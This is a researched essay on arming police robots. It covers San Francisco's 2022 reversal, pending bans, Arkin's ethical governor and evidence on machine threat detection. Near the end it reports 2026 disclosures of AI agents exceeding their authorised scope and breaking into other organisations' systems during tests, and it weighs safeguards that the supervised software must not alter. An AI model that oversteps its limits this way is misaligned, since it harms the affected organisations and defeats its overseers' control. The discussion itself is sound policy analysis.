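San Francisco tried both approaches within eight days in 2022. A California law, AB 481, requires police departments to get their local governing body's approval for a written policy on military-style equipment. The city's police acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017 but had no policy specifically on using them for force before 2022.

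The draft allowed police to use the robots in training, arrests, critical incidents, emergencies and searches under warrant, and to inspect suspicious devices. It permitted deadly force only when the risk to life was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD" (EFF, 2022). EFF objected that police could take an armed robot to every arrest, even if they could rarely use it to kill. The sentence on deadly force also does not clearly require officers to try anything else first. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, added last-minute amendments that limited lethal use to cases where police had exhausted the alternatives, according to Symon (2022), in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations*.

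The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. The San Francisco Police Department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put guns on robots, but wanted the option of sending one with an explosive charge to breach a building and incapacitate or disorient someone violent inside. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise this, and trained officers would control the robot throughout. The policy was therefore a good example of the narrow line, because it required a human operator, a senior human decision-maker and imminent danger to life.

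The department classed such an explosive charge as intermediate force, but as a higher category if it seriously injured or killed someone. An officer therefore cannot be sure of the category until after the explosion, which is a problem for any rule that bans only "deadly" force by robots.

More than a hundred people protested at City Hall the following Monday. The press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* also reports doubts about whether the first vote had complied with state transparency requirements. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who changed sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

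On 6 December the board barred police from using robots for deadly force and returned the question to a committee, which could propose limited exceptions later. Accounts agree on this outcome but differ on the vote count. NPR (2022) reported that the vote was unanimous, while Aaron Swartz Day's *Transcription & Video/Audio of "No Killer Robots" Press Conference* (2022), a page by campaigners, gives it as 8 to 3. The two figures may refer to separate motions, since the board both amended the policy and copied the file for further debate.

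San Francisco's ordinance on police equipment took effect on 22 January 2023, according to American Legal Publishing's table of city ordinances. In June 2026, campaigners were still citing the city's ban as the first of its kind. Oakland police had proposed a similar policy in October 2022 but dropped it within a week after a public outcry, EFF reports.

Both reversals show that armed police robots were unpopular. They provide little evidence about whether remote-controlled robots would save lives or lead to more deaths, because neither city ever used one under its policy. San Francisco also did not ban all armed police robots, since its rule covers only deadly force.

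### How remote control could become autonomy

Someone who has no objection to a remote-controlled armed robot may still worry that it could be made autonomous. Such a robot already has a camera, a computer, motors to point the weapon and a trigger that responds to an electronic command, so an engineer may need no new parts. The manufacturer could replace the operator with a software update that recognises a person and sends the firing command.

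The change could also be gradual. Each new version of the software could take over another step leading to a shot, until the operator does little more than confirm it. In 2016 the ACLU expected robots to gradually get better at steering around obstacles and aiming weapons without close human control.

Unreliable radio links add to the pressure to let armed robots act on their own. Stanley warns that signals between operator and robot may degrade and that hackers may interfere with them. Better encryption would help against hackers, but letting the robot continue without its operator is a tempting remedy for a lost signal.

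None of these changes has to alter how the robot looks. A city council could approve a remote-controlled weapon one year and own a largely autonomous one three years later without voting on the change. The best reason for banning all armed police robots is that an inspector can see whether a robot carries a weapon but not who or what decides when it fires.

Fussell's article, in which Asaro discusses SWAT teams, also cites Patrick Lin, a professor at Cal Poly, who points out that military drones started out purely as reconnaissance aircraft. That history supports the prediction that unarmed robots will acquire weapons. It gives less support to the prediction that armed robots will then choose for themselves when to fire, because human crews decided when American Predator drones fired for as long as the aircraft was in service.

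The United States military now seems more interested in autonomy. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an "Autonomous Warfare Command" to speed up the military's adoption of robotics, drones and artificial intelligence, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). So armed remote-controlled robots can stay under human control for decades, but only as long as their owners choose to keep them that way.

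Supporters of a narrow ban can answer that the law could require a separate firing circuit that the robot's main computer cannot operate and that responds only to a switch in the operator's hand. An ordinary software update then could not remove the human from the act of firing. But the updated software could still take over much of the decision by selecting the target and signaling when to press the switch. To prevent that, the law would also have to limit what the software may recommend, and somebody would have to inspect every new version.

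Critics of a wide ban can also point out that it is easy to break, since the Dallas robot had no weapon until police gave it one. But officers who strap explosives to a robot know that they are arming it, and nobody can dispute it afterwards. A ban only on robots that decide for themselves could be broken unknowingly, because officers who install a software update may not realise that it lets the robot decide whether to use force.

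### What the law covers in late 2026

In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), EFF calls for a law that covers both drones and ground robots and forbids police to harm people with them in any way, whether with bullets, Tasers, pepper spray or a deliberate collision. EFF also wants cities and states to refuse to buy armed models, because it is much harder to take a tool away from police than to stop them from acquiring it. For now, EFF says, whether police arm their drones depends more on the manufacturers' ethics than on any law. One company was already planning school trials of drones that shoot irritants.

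Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bars anyone, including police, from flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. The term covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so it is arguable whether pepper spray counts. The section does not apply to ground robots.

A 2015 North Dakota law forbids police to use drones with lethal weapons. Its sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons, but after police lobbying the legislature limited the ban to lethal ones, so it does not cover Tasers or tear gas. Virginia forbids state and local police to use any "weaponized" drone, with a narrow exception for work at a few facilities on Wallops Island.

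Since California's veto, Massachusetts has gone furthest towards a wide ban that also covers ground robots. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would impose at least 18 months in custody on anyone who makes, sells, possesses or operates an armed robot. The bill covers machines that respond to an operator's commands, sensor data or both. It would also ban anyone, including police, from physically restraining a person with a robot. People harmed by a violation could sue, and police would have to report every use of an armed robot.

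Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives and to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Police might argue that the second exception permits the kind of breaching charge San Francisco wanted, because a locked door is property even if a gunman is standing behind it. The bill does not directly address a blast that officers expect to injure someone on the other side.

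The Massachusetts House passed the bill on 20 May 2026 with one vote against. At the end of August, LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it as pending in the Senate's Ways and Means Committee. Formal sessions had traditionally ended on 31 July. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules allow later sessions for bills in conference committees, where the two chambers negotiate a common text. H.5444 had not reached a conference committee, so it was unlikely to pass as a separate bill. In July, Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* had mentioned that its text could instead be added to a larger bill on economic development.

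New York City has considered a ban for longer. A 2021 proposal, which Human Rights Watch recommended as a model for other places, was only fifteen lines long. According to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, it would have barred the city's police from using or threatening to use a robot "armed with any weapon", but it never became law. Council member Jennifer Gutierrez proposed a similar bill in April 2026, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Department policy already forbids armed robots, but police leaders can change that policy themselves, while a law would stand unless the council repealed it.

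Two New York state senators proposed in 2021 to ban police from using weaponised robots, whether a computer or a person controlled them, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022). A more recent New York bill, S3133, is aimed at civilians and covers both remote-controlled and AI-powered machines, according to Inquirer's *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that a Montana bill would also have applied to local police.

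In 2026 Liliana Bakhtiari, an Atlanta council member, introduced the H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act, which would prohibit the city from buying or accepting weaponised AI systems and autonomous weapons. She says that it would also ban drones that fire Tasers. That may depend on how the drone works, because a pilot can aim and fire a Taser from a drone without any AI. A ban based on autonomy could still let the police buy such a drone.

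| Measure | Status | Police | Drones | Less-lethal weapons | Remote control and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drone rule | Enacted 2018 | Yes, unless the regulator gives permission | Drones only | Only those that can readily cause serious injury | Both |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2015 | Yes | Drones only | No | Both |
| Virginia | Enacted | Yes | Drones only | Not specified | Both |
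| San Francisco policy | In effect since January 2023 | Yes | No | No | Both |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed by the House; in a Senate committee at the end of August 2026 | Yes, except for explosives and property | Yes | Yes | Both |
| New York City bill | Proposed April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Both |
| New York State S3133 | Proposed | No | Yes | Not specified | Both |
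| Atlanta H.A.L.T. Act | Proposed October 2026 | Yes, through city purchases | Yes | Yes, according to its sponsor | Aimed at AI and autonomous weapons |

Almost none of these measures distinguishes remote-controlled robots from autonomous ones. The enacted measures therefore apply to autonomous robots too, but only to those within their other limits. The federal rule and both state drone laws would not cover an autonomous ground robot with a Taser, because it does not fly. The San Francisco policy would not cover it either, unless the Taser counted as deadly force.

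City councils also have no authority over federal agencies, and states can do very little to restrict how federal officers do their jobs. Stanley mentioned in 2022 that Customs and Border Protection was testing unarmed robot dogs on the border. If a federal agency decided to arm such a robot, Congress or the agency's own leadership would have to stop it.

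## The case for allowing machines to decide

Some people would let a police robot choose a target and fire once it had proved reliable enough. They think people often make mistakes when using lethal force and that a machine might make fewer. Much of their case comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded. He writes about soldiers, but police officers share most of the weaknesses he finds in them.

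### Why a machine might judge better

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, points out that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who cannot tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, move closer and look again, since the army would lose only a machine if the figure attacked.

Robots also do not panic or want revenge. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, a problem known as scenario fulfilment. He cites the crew of the American warship Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Similarly, a police officer told by a dispatcher that a man has a gun can mistake the man's phone for one.

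Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, applies similar reasoning to American police. Robots do not get tired or bored, and he thinks programmers could give them objective criteria that would greatly reduce racial bias, though he acknowledges that programs can be biased too. One of his examples is Daniel Shaver, an unarmed man in Arizona whom officers under obvious stress shot dead when he did not exactly follow their orders about his hands. A robot could have waited to see whether he was reaching for anything.

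A robot may also react faster than a remote operator, because it does not have to send video and wait for a command. It can also leave a better record by logging what its sensors registered and which rule it applied, whereas an officer's account of a shooting depends on memory and may be self-serving. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) want such a system to explain both its use of lethal force and its refusals. They advise against machine learning in the parts that apply ethical rules, because people can read and correct a written rule. A learned model's log may explain very little, since it may record only that the model gave an object a high score for "gun".

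### How an "ethical governor" would check a shot

Arkin's main technical proposal is an *ethical governor*, a program that stands between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the weapon that carries them out. He named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. Suppose that engineers adapted it for police, and that a robot's software proposed shooting a man in a shopping centre. The governor would take these steps:

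1. It turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "he is holding a rifle" and "there is a bystander behind him".
2. It compares the certainty of the target identification with a threshold that people set beforehand. If the certainty is too low, the robot holds fire and may look for a better view.
3. It goes through a list of prohibitions. A single match, such as "he has surrendered", blocks the shot.
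4. It goes through a list of obligations. At least one rule must positively require the shot, such as "stop anyone who is about to kill".
5. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would stop him with the least harm to others. If every option would do too much harm, it blocks the shot.
6. It releases the weapon, or it refuses and reports which rule was responsible.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than a list of forbidden acts, because Arkin and colleagues require a lethal act to be obligatory and not merely permissible. Before a mission, the operator must also read every rule that could require killing and accept each one by ticking a box. Only a human may override a prohibition, and that person takes responsibility for doing so.

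Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated military drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi nearby. The governor chose a bombing position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The group made up the weapon statistics for these tests, and Arkin describes the research as "baby-steps".

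The taxi shows one difficulty in giving the governor to police. The law of war tolerates some harm to bystanders if the target is important enough, but a police force could hardly accept a program that does the same. Engineers could fix this by setting the permitted harm close to zero, but the list of obligations is harder to adapt. An army can order its drone to attack enemy convoys. *Garner* and Principle 9 only set out when police *may* shoot, so somebody would have to write rules for when a robot *must* kill, or else drop the fourth step and lose much of the protection.

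The governor also has no way to check whether its inputs are accurate. If the vision software misclassifies a phone as a rifle, the robot can kill an unarmed man even when every later step works correctly. Arkin's group assumed that robots would eventually recognise targets accurately. Establishing whether police robots could do so would require measuring their error rates.

### How much autonomy Arkin and Sinclair accept

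Both authors are more cautious than these advantages might suggest. Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers know whether they can save civilians, and he would accept a ban if they cannot. He would use them only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, alongside soldiers and with human overrides. He also prefers using them in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, because they would be less likely to encounter civilians. That condition excludes nearly all police work, since almost everyone the police deal with is a civilian.

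Sinclair proposes that the more a robot decides for itself, the less lethal its weapons should be. He calls a robot "semi-autonomous" if it shares the work with a person who still decides whether to use force.

| Robot | Who decides to use force | Force that Sinclair accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled or semi-autonomous, on patrol with a human partner | The human operator | Any lawful force, including deadly force |
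| Fully autonomous, working with a human partner | The robot | Less-lethal weapons, such as a Taser or pepper spray |
| Fully autonomous, with a firearm | The robot | None until AI is technically mature and society accepts it |
| High-flying drone that watches a whole city | Operator or drone | None |

The second row is his main concession to autonomy, and it has conditions. He assumes that the robot's sensors and software make decisions at least as well as a patrol officer. He suggests programming it to act only when the situation strictly meets every criterion, and letting its human partner interrupt it. But a Taser can kill, as he acknowledges, so a robot that decides by itself to use one could still cause a death that no person chose.

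Sinclair thinks that a court applying *Garner* could one day find a killing by an autonomous robot reasonable, if the robot had identified the right person, the crime was serious and the person had ignored an order to stop. He wants a stricter test for such robots, which would weigh the benefit to society of letting them kill against the risk, and he believes that for now the risk is greater. His objection therefore depends on the present state of the technology and of public opinion, and it could disappear if those change.

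### The argument from fewer deaths

The permissive position depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Police officers kill some people wrongly.
2. In at least some situations, a machine would kill fewer people wrongly while protecting the public equally well.
3. The state should use the method that causes fewer wrongful deaths.
4. So a law that forbids the machine costs lives.

Arkin makes this argument about war, writing that there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do. Human Rights Watch says armies have a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities. Arkin finds it inconsistent that the organisation also wants to ban autonomous weapons before anyone knows whether they would protect civilians better.

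The argument is powerful because the machine only has to do better than the people it replaces, and Arkin thinks soldiers have set a low standard. A mother whose unarmed son was killed by a frightened officer may find little comfort in knowing that a human made the decision. Those who believe that killing by machine violates human dignity reject the third premise, but even someone who accepts it has several reasons to doubt the second.

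Fewer mistakes per encounter do not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose that officers in some country have 10,000 armed encounters a year and kill someone wrongly in one out of 500, causing 20 wrongful deaths. Robots that made half as many mistakes per encounter would reduce this to 10. But if cheap robots led police to seek 30,000 such encounters, the number would rise to 30. The ACLU expects robots to make police use force more often, though Reason (2020) concedes that they may sometimes make violence less likely, because officers no longer have to fear for their safety.

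### A robot cannot claim self-defence

As Asaro observed, a robot cannot claim self-defence, which is how police almost always justify a killing. An officer may be entitled to shoot a man who runs at him with a knife in an empty corridor, but a robot can back away or let the man break its camera. Arkin and colleagues believe that a robot should value civilian lives above its own existence.

The same point affects lesser police powers. Simmons (2020), in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers*, examines automated policing under *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop people on reasonable suspicion and pat them down for weapons. The Court allowed the pat-down to protect the officer and others nearby. That reason largely disappears when a robot stops someone on an empty street. If the robot may not search him to protect itself, it is hard to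 see how it could shoot him for that reason.

The defence of others remains a justification for lethal force. Sinclair includes the shooting of a dangerous fleeing suspect under *Garner* in this category, because police may shoot such a person only for the danger he poses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that judges consider the "diminished justifications for self-defense" when they assess force by police robots.

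A robot's greatest advantage over an officer is that it can wait before shooting. This helps supporters of autonomous robots, but it also weakens their case for arming one, because waiting is least useful in the cases where a robot would need a gun. When a robot saves a life by waiting, an unarmed robot could have done the same. A weapon makes a difference only when somebody else is in danger, and that person may die while the robot waits.

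The number of justified shootings could also rise again. Under Sinclair's rules, a patrol robot works beside an officer, so it might shoot to defend its partner in many of the situations where officers now shoot to defend themselves. Arming the robot could also create new reasons to shoot. If an attacker tried to seize its gun, police could argue that the robot had to shoot him because he might endanger everyone nearby if he got it.

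### Comparing the robot with a calm officer

People who favour autonomous robots usually compare them with a frightened officer at close range. But police who own a robot can also send it in unarmed and let an officer in a safe place decide what to do next. That officer has the same pictures an autonomous robot would use and can take just as much time.

Sinclair mentions a case in Virginia where two police drones helped officers arrest an armed woman they would probably have shot otherwise. This is good evidence that robots can prevent deaths, but it does not support letting them decide to kill, because the arrest did not require a drone to decide anything about lethal force.

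An autonomous armed robot could fire sooner than a remotely controlled one, would not depend on a radio link, and would need fewer staff. Sinclair writes that remote control saves no officers because it only moves them from the street to a control room. One person can supervise several robots only if the robots work largely by themselves. A police department may have good reasons to want to save money this way, but the saving does not support the argument that autonomous robots would reduce deaths.

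Speed is a more serious advantage. If a gunman is firing into a crowd, someone may die because an operator takes two seconds longer than a computer. Remote operators can also be prejudiced, and they may trust a computer's recommendation too readily. So an autonomous robot might do better than a remote operator in a few situations. To prove it, somebody would have to test the robot against a calm operator with equally good information. Arkin's simulations only tested whether the governor followed its rules, so they provide no evidence either way.

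### One fault in every robot

Even a fair test of average performance could be misleading, because robots that run the same software share all of its flaws, while officers mostly make their mistakes separately. One officer may panic while another in the same position holds fire. Officers who went through the same bad training can share a fault, but they still differ in temperament and experience.

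In the example above, robots kill 10 people wrongly in a normal year and officers kill 20. Suppose the manufacturer installs a faulty update on every robot, which makes them mistake phones for guns. For one day, until somebody notices, they kill wrongly in half of their encounters. There are about 27 encounters a day, so the fault adds about 14 deaths. This brings the robots' total for the year to about 24, more than the officers' 20.

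This doesn't defeat the permissive case by itself, because such a day would have to occur in about three years out of four to cancel the robots' advantage on average. Police could also try each update on 5 per cent of the robots first, which would reduce the expected 14 deaths to less than one. But these calculations assume that somebody knows how often bad days will occur, and a trial without one would show only the robots' normal performance.

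An attack by hackers is harder to allow for, because averages from past years cannot predict it. An intruder can choose the worst possible day, such as during a large protest, and make every robot fire at people who are holding nothing. Arkin lists cybersecurity among the objections to autonomous weapons, though he believes there are good answers to them. A separate firing circuit would make it hard for intruders to fire a remote-controlled weapon, but an autonomous robot cannot have that safeguard, because its computer must be able to fire.

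Shared software also makes a second opinion less useful. If two officers each misjudge a certain kind of scene one time in ten, and do so independently, they will both be wrong only one time in a hundred. Two robots that err as often, but have the same software and nearly the same view, will both be wrong about one time in ten. Real officers influence each other, so a second officer helps less than this example suggests, but still helps.

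A system can also exceed its orders without being hacked. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that advanced AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, had acted outside their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' computer systems. This happened during security tests, some of which Anthropic had misconfigured. The incidents involved software agents rather than police robots, so they cannot show how often an armed robot would misbehave, but they give reason to doubt that a capable system will stay within its limits just because it is instructed to. A governor that can block the weapon would be a better safeguard than an instruction, as long as the software it supervises cannot alter the governor or the evidence it receives.

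### What survives of the permissive case

The argument from fewer deaths still shows that a ban based only on poor performance should not be permanent. If an autonomous robot defended other people better than a calm operator could, even after allowing for shared faults and intrusion, forbidding it would lead to more deaths. The ban would then need another justification, such as dignity. *Robots and Respect*, a review of the debate between Arkin and his critics, concludes that the philosophical case against autonomous weapons in war is weaker than some critics claim but still strong enough to justify prohibiting them.

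Police could also have many of the benefits that Arkin describes without giving a machine the power to kill. A robot can enter a building by itself, wait, record what happens and give an officer time to think. Arkin also suggests that autonomous weapons could decide when *not* to fire, and that ethical advisory systems could help human soldiers. Police could combine these ideas by putting a governor on a remote-controlled weapon. The operator would decide whether to shoot, and the program could only block the shot, for example if the suspect had raised his hands or a child had run behind him.

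In the example above, officers killed wrongly in one encounter out of 500. If a governor blocked half of those shots, the rate would fall to one in 1,000, the same as for the autonomous robots, without letting a machine initiate a killing. The governor would sometimes block a justified shot, and a hostage might die as a result. Letting the operator override it would prevent some of those deaths, but a frightened or prejudiced operator could also override it when it was right to block the shot.

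## How reliably a machine can identify a lethal threat

The case for letting police robots decide to use lethal force depends on how accurately they can identify a threat. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on how well machines recognise guns and faces, a little on how AI models judge people, and much less on whether any machine can tell that a person is about to kill.

### What a camera can measure and what the law asks

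Software compares patterns in a picture with those it has learned. It can report an object shaped like a gun or a face that resembles a stored photograph, usually with a score for how strong the resemblance is. Under the law, whether deadly force is justified depends on what the person is about to do, which a correct report may not show.

| What software can report | What police need to know before shooting | Who else fits the report |
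|---|---|---|
| An object shaped like a gun | Whether he is about to fire it at someone | A security guard, a lawful gun owner, an officer in plain clothes |
| A face that resembles a stored photograph | Whether he threatens anyone now | A wanted man waiting for a bus |
| Raised arms | Whether he is surrendering | Somebody waving for help |
| A person running towards a crowd | What he intends | A father looking for his child |

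In June 2021 a gunman in Arvada, Colorado, killed a police officer. Johnny Hurley, a bystander with a handgun, shot the gunman and then picked up his rifle. Another officer saw a man holding a rifle and killed Hurley. A perfect gun detector would have correctly detected the rifle in Hurley's hands, but that would not have established whether he was a threat.

Isaacs and colleagues mention South Korean robots designed to detect abnormal activity such as aggressive behaviour, which is closer to the legal question of whether a person poses a lethal threat. But a man who shouts and waves his arms may be drunk, frightened or trying to warn people, and his movements alone are not enough to tell which.

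### Guns on camera

A gun detector can flag something harmless, which is called a *false positive*, or miss a real gun. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) shows a program mistaking a student's book for a gun, an error it stopped making once it also analyzed the student's posture. The paper also explains that a program can miss a real gun when the person's hand covers it. An ordinary camera cannot see a gun under a coat either. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) adds that guns are often tiny in the picture, and that poor light and low video quality make them harder to find.

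Developers report good results in their own tests. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a detector found 90.2 per cent of the weapons in 2,191 images not used to train it, and 94.3 per cent of its detections were right. But about four in five of those images contained a weapon, so the detector had few chances to raise a false alarm. On a street where almost nobody has a gun, a far larger share of its detections would be wrong.

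Independent tests are scarce. The ACLU complains that the public lacks complete figures for false positives and misses, and that Evolv, which makes weapon scanners, refused to sell one for independent testing.

One school district, EUSD, tested a gun-detection product called Omnilert by having armed officers walk in front of its cameras. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes an older camera that raised three alerts, slowly, although the officers repeatedly walked in and out of view with weapons drawn. In a car park, an officer walked around with a rifle for a long time, but the system detected it only twice, which EUSD called "a concern". Poor light and badly placed cameras explained some of the misses. The trial is four years old and covered one product, so it cannot show how well today's systems work. But performance varied considerably between cameras at the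 same site, which matters for a robot that has to work wherever police send it.

### Faces

The public evidence on face recognition is much better, because NIST, the US standards agency, regularly runs free tests of algorithms that developers submit. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation on NIST's work, Grother (2026) reports that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it as the best match even when they searched with a photograph of him in shadow or with his head turned 90 degrees.

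He concludes that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, and the stored photograph is not too old. The image must also be unmanipulated and have only limited quality problems. Even then he makes exceptions, such as for twins.

In 2017 NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* found that algorithms could identify people in video almost as well as in posed photographs, but only if the video images were as good as those from passport gates. A police robot would often not get pictures that good. A drone, for example, looks down steeply at people who are moving and have no reason to face it. Algorithms have improved a lot since 2017, and NIST planned harder conditions for its 2024 video test, including elevated cameras and distances of 300 metres or more.

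A blurred picture can make the program produce false matches as well as miss people. Grother shows that an image of just 32 by 24 pixels can get a high match score when the program compares it with a picture of somebody else.

Error rates also differ between groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, better lighting and camera angles can reduce the differences in missed matches, but differences in false matches remain even in excellent photographs. Grother gives figures for one algorithm that compared photographs of different men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold for everyone. It wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 among men from eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 among men from West Africa.

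Such differences grow when a program searches a list. If a patrol robot used this threshold to compare every passer-by with 1,000 photographs of men from his own region, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly match about 4 per cent of the eastern European men and 48 per cent of the West African men. Police would need a much stricter threshold for such a search, which would lower both figures, but the West African men would probably still face more false matches.

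Algorithms are usually better than people at comparing strangers' faces. Grother considers them far superior, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. Humans may do better with faces they know well, or when a small feature such as a scar rules out a match. Even so, false matches have contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to a March 2026 count by the Federation of American Scientists. A correct match identifies a person, which may affect how police approach him, but it does not show that he is about to hurt anyone.

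### AI models that judge people

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can answer almost any question about a scene, including whether someone looks dangerous. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a surveillance system that uses one to assess threats in context, rather than only drawing a box around a weapon.

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, tested whether such models answer "Cannot tell" when a picture doesn't contain enough information. They showed eight models 1,505 cropped photographs of faces. Nine of the multiple-choice questions concerned law enforcement, including "Does this person likely pose a security threat?" and one asking whether anything in the picture might justify police force. The correct answer to eight of the nine was "Cannot tell", because a face alone doesn't provide enough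 evidence. The other question asked whether the picture showed anything that someone could mistake for a weapon, and the correct answer was "No".

The eight models' accuracy ranged from 7.0 per cent, for Llama-3.2-Vision, to 86.4 per cent, for GPT-5.2. A program that ignored the pictures and always answered "Cannot tell" would have scored 89 per cent.

The photographs show no hands, weapons or surroundings, so the test measures whether a model refrains from judging, not whether it judges well. A program that always declined to answer would do well on the test but be useless to police, because it would never identify an attacker. Answering "No" to the question about a security threat also counted as wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model called an innocent person dangerous.

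On average, the rate of unfavourable answers to these questions differed by only about two percentage points between racial groups. Khazaie and colleagues warn that this small gap is not reassuring, because a model can treat every group equally badly. A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference. If a model labelled 0.1 per cent of one group dangerous and 0.9 per cent of another, the gap would be less than one point, but members of the second group would be nine times as likely to be labelled dangerous.

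Tests on actual police footage are rarer. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran several systems, including three models released in 2026, on 27 recordings from British officers' body cameras, 118 minutes in all. Each system had to list what happened, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, and transcribe who said what. The recordings did not support 13.6 per cent of the events listed by the best system and 29.5 per cent of those listed by the worst. The systems attributed between 28 and 48 per cent of the utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer.

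All the systems did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. This is a bad sign for their use in lethal encounters, which are often loud and can turn on who shouted "I'll kill you". However, the sample was small, and most recordings came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents. Another AI model classified which events had support, though its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 96 of 100 events. The systems were also tested on describing past events, which is a different task from predicting the next one.

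Telling a language model that a suspect is Black can change the urgency it assigns to an emergency call, but the evidence is too mixed to say that models always treat Black suspects as more dangerous. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), eleven models read transcripts of emergency calls with and without the information that the suspect was a Black man. The added information made almost no difference for a stabbing and a street fight in progress. Five models rated the English version of a call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar as more urgent when told the man was Black, while seven rated a call from someone being followed home as less urgent. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) used 75 questions based on Korean police manuals, which test knowledge of police procedure rather than the ability to assess a live scene.

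Research on robots has mostly concerned dangers other than lethal threats. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested how well models could warn of danger in recordings of mobile robots, but mainly in cases where the robot came too close to something or touched it. Because the runs were recorded, a warning could not change what happened next. But a police robot affects the scene it is judging, since its arrival may prompt a man to raise his hands, run or grab a hostage.

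Even detecting a person can be less reliable for some groups than for others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races.

### How often officers are wrong

A machine that makes mistakes could still identify threats better than an officer. Psychologists have studied officers' mistakes with a computer game in which a man appears holding a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. The player has less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

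In an experiment published in 2007, Joshua Correll and colleagues had police officers and members of the public play a game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. The officers were faster and more accurate. Both groups were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was black and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. But only the public needed less evidence to shoot a black man than a white one. Training or experience may therefore protect officers, at least in a game, from some of the errors that prejudice causes.

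Like a gun detector, the game does not distinguish armed people who are a threat from those who are not. Players must shoot everyone who has a gun, so a player who shot Hurley would score a point. Guns are also far more common in the game than on the street, and nobody is in danger. Its error rates therefore don't measure how often officers misjudge real people.

Police officers have mistaken both unarmed people and armed colleagues for lethal threats. In 1999 four New York officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, who was unarmed, after apparently taking his wallet for a gun. In 2009 a New York officer killed Omar Edwards, an off-duty colleague in plain clothes who had drawn his gun and was chasing a man who had broken into his car. A robot that could take the risk of waiting might have spared Diallo. It would have had more trouble with Edwards, because he was running through the street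 with a gun.

Turning such cases into a rate is much harder. The Washington Post counted about 1,000 fatal police shootings a year in the United States between 2015 and 2024, but nobody can tell from that count how many were mistakes. Knowing whether the person shot was armed doesn't settle the question, because an unarmed man may be strangling someone and an armed man may not be threatening anyone. A rate would also have to include the times officers considered whether someone was dangerous and rightly held fire, which nobody counts.

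Annual figures still give a rough upper limit on how often US police wrongly kill people. Around 50 million Americans have contact with the police each year. Even if every one of the 1,000 fatal shootings were a mistake, officers would wrongly kill about one person in 50,000, or 0.002 per cent. This rate is not a fair measure of judgement under pressure, because most contacts are harmless throughout. It also leaves out people whom officers wrongly shot but did not kill, or wrongly held at gunpoint. But it shows how low a machine's error rate would have to be if police let it judge everyone it saw.

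### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

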